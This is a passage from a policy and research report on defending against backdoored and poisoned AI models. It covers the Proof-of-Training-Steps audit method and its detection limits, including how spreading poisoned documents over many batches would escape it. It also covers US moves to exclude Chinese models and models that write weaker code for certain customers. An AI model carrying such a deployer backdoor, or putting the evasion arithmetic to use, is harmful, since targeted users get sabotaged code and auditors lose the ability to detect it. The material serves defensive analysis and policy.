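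A developer can divide the work so that nobody can choose the data, change the training code and release the weights alone. In particular, the person who trains the model shouldn't also hold the signing key. Suppose that each of 20 employees has an independent 1% chance of working for an attacker. The chance that the team includes at least one such person is 18%, but the chance of at least two is 1.7%. The real benefit is probably smaller, because an intelligence service that has recruited one employee may recruit a colleague too. Dividing the work is hardest for small teams, such as a ministry's four engineers who all do a bit of everything.

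### Proof-of-Training-Steps

Dividing the work helps only if a colleague can tell what the trainer actually did. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose a way to check this during training, called Proof-of-Training-Steps. It has five stages:

1. The trainer and an auditor start with the same saved weights.
2. The trainer runs one training step, in which the model reads one batch of data and all its weights change slightly.
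3. The trainer gives the auditor the new weights and the recipe for the step, including the batch, the settings and the random seeds.
4. The auditor goes back to the saved weights, freezes the early layers and repeats the step for only the last layer or the last few.
5. The auditor compares the two versions of those layers and accepts the step if

‖W_auditor − W_trainer‖ < ε

The left side is the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights. Even honest runs differ slightly, so the auditor repeats some of them to find a suitable limit, ε.

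To check a single training step, the auditor can freeze the early layers and check only the last ones, because the change in the last layers depends on the starting weights and the batch, which are the same for the trainer and the auditor. Over several steps, freezing affects the result because the trainer's early layers change while the auditor's stay fixed. Detection got worse when the auditor tried to cover several steps at once.

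Seddik and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning four small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. When the trainer claimed that a batch was clean but had poisoned 10% of it, the auditor could detect this in most of the models by checking only the last layer. For Llama 3.2, that worked only when at least 50% of the batch was poisoned, and the auditor had to check a few more layers to detect smaller amounts. The method also caught trainers who secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps. A check took as little as a third as long as a training step.

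Pretraining would be a harder test. Suppose a model with 13 billion parameters is trained on 260 billion tokens in 65,000 steps, each using a batch of 4 million tokens, and an insider adds 250 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the documents all go into one batch, they make up about 10% of it, enough for the method to detect. But an auditor who checks a random tenth of the steps has a 90% chance of missing that batch. If the insider spreads the documents over 250 batches, the auditor will check about 25 of them, but the poison will make up only 0.04% of each, over 200 times less than the smallest share Seddik and colleagues tested.

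Even a perfect version would prove only that the trainer followed the stated recipe. The method can catch an insider who swaps the data, or training software that does so unnoticed, as long as the auditor doesn't use the same altered software. It can't catch web pages or purchased examples that were poisoned before they reached the trainer, because the trainer would honestly declare the poisoned batch, and the auditor would repeat the step with it, get the same weights and approve them.

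The auditor also needs the data, the saved weights and the same hardware as the trainer. A ministry could arrange this for its own training run, but a customer could use the method on a foreign model only if the developer opened its training to an outsider. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls for such access, so that independent auditors can examine the data, the filters and each stage of training. Semgrep sells software that scans code for flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

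### Should governments exclude Chinese models?

American policy began with one company, DeepSeek. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology, but not national security systems, and that agencies can ask for exceptions. Private companies may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, promotes a bill that would ban all foreign adversaries' models from federal systems.

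Booz Allen wants to ban any model from government and critical infrastructure unless someone can prove it trustworthy, arguing that nobody will be able to trace a model's code once developers have built it into their products. Taken literally, this standard would exclude every model, including American ones, because no known method can prove a model trustworthy. In practice, Booz Allen applies the standard to the Chinese models it tested.

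In November 2026 Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, published the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It describes an inquiry into where the models come from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them. Its fifth and last finding, in the text published by Garbarino's committee, is that the risks are growing along with the abilities of Chinese models, whose behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This wording fits an accidental difference as well as a deployer backdoor, and the finding includes no accusation that anyone planted a backdoor.

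The report makes 12 recommendations in five groups: build an American alternative, know which models are running, share information about threats and strengthen defences, penalise the copying of American models, and set lasting rules with allies. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names five of the recommendations:

- an American programme for open-weight models
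- a standard for documenting where models come from
- an AI bill of materials
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models

The chairmen also want American developers of open-weight models to have access to federal computers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

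The chairmen's main argument for acting early is the history of Huawei and ZTE, whose network equipment a congressional committee called a threat in 2012. Carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. They expect models to be harder to remove, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without mentioning the original. That is a good reason to require a bill of materials, with or without a ban. A contractor that compares two models also needs to know whether both descend from the same one.

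Excluding a model can be justified even if nobody planted a backdoor in it. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese systems spreads security weaknesses and gives Beijing leverage without anyone there taking action. An agency that gets weaker code because of a side effect of training has reason enough to choose another model. But a ban based on nationality treats Qwen3-Coder and Kimi alike, although the evidence of weaker code for American customers is far stronger for Qwen3-Coder.

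Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, argues that a general ban on Chinese models would be unenforceable. Dozens of sites offer copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, intermediaries can relay requests to the online versions, and a broad ban would catch thousands of modified models whose makers have no connection to Chinese intelligence. He proposes that sites hosting models document each model's origin and scan it for known signs of poisoning, and that models on American cloud services reach minimum scores on safety tests. He would also require providers to disclose where they process users' data, and bar federal contractors from using models that process data on servers within a foreign adversary's reach.

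These standards would do little about a deployer backdoor. A model with one could pass the safety tests, and a contractor that ran Qwen on its own servers would satisfy the data rule and still receive flawed code. Fedasiuk accepts that no certificate can guarantee that a model has no backdoor. He hopes to deter casual attackers and to establish who is responsible when a serious attack succeeds.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, because Fedasiuk objects to a ban across the whole economy but calls some of the existing bans and bills on government use sensible first steps, and the ban Smalley describes covers only federal contracts and sensitive functions. A government can enforce such a rule fairly well, because it can refuse to pay suppliers who don't disclose which models they use. For a defence contractor, a ban prevents backdoors from arriving in a Chinese developer's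 weights, but it means using a more expensive or less capable model. It doesn't prevent backdoors introduced through poisoned web pages, purchased data or insiders at American developers, and an American model trained on a Chinese model's answers could still pick up their flaws.

### National models, and American models seen from abroad

A government that trusts neither American nor Chinese developers can pay for a national model. Fedasiuk reports that Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as its foundation. Building on an existing model saves most of the cost of pretraining but keeps weights that could contain a backdoor. Training from scratch would remove that route for a backdoor but leave the others. Several governments could share the cost, but each would then have to trust the others' staff and data. The United States is also offering to include partner countries' leading AI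 companies in its own export packages, which would make those countries less dependent on China but more dependent on the United States.

A ministry in Berlin or Brasília could apply American arguments about Chinese models to American ones. Fedasiuk's case against Chinese developers rests partly on a law that requires them to assist the state's intelligence work. American law can also compel companies to hand over foreigners' data, though neither country's law proves that its government has ordered a backdoor. Booz Allen found that Claude wrote better code when the customer was an American federal agency, and its researchers think this customer signalled to the model that the code had to be ready for real use. The difference seems harmless and may be chance, but a German ministry could check whether it gets equally good code by giving the model identical tasks for a German, an American and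 a Chinese ministry.

The best American models are in one respect harder to trust from abroad than Chinese ones, because most are available only online. A foreign ministry can't inspect their weights, keep its prompts at home or stop the provider from changing the model. An American open-weight model such as Nvidia's Nemotron avoids these problems. But an ally has less motive for sabotage and more to lose if it is discovered, so a NATO member could reasonably accept an American model and reject a Chinese one after identical tests. A country in a serious dispute with Washington might reasonably do the opposite. Semgrep argues that buyers should worry about any model whose history they can't examine, whichever country it comes from.

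### Do defenders have the advantage?

The reasons for optimism about secret loyalties partly apply to deployer backdoors. An attacker has to check that the hidden behaviour works, so some test must be able to reveal it, and defenders can plant the same behaviour in practice models to learn its signs. The list of people a model might secretly serve is short, perhaps 25 leading officials and executives, or up to 2,000 if it includes every insider with access to training. One attacker is unlikely to have reached every developer, so defenders can use models from different companies to check one another. Defenders who discover an attack can also remove the person responsible and retrain the model, whereas an accidental fault may return after retraining.

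Each of these advantages is weaker against a deployer backdoor. The attacker's test works because the attacker knows the trigger, and Semgrep says there is no reliable way to find backdoors, particularly those aimed at a specific user. A list of possible beneficiaries doesn't reveal the victim or the condition, and the automated auditor in the politician experiment needed the condition as well as the politician's name. Models that learned from the same poisoned pages can't be relied on to correct each other. A state that loses one insider can recruit another. If the only evidence is a modest excess of ordinary flaws, it may be impossible to show that there was an attacker.

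The argument is strongest for a developer watching its own staff and for a target that tests under its own name, since both have information that an outsider would have to guess. It is weakest for a customer who downloads a finished model from a developer it distrusts, because that developer has the training records and could have run every published test before release. But that developer would be risking its whole business abroad on a backdoor that one leaked training record could expose. As of July 2026, Semgrep knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.
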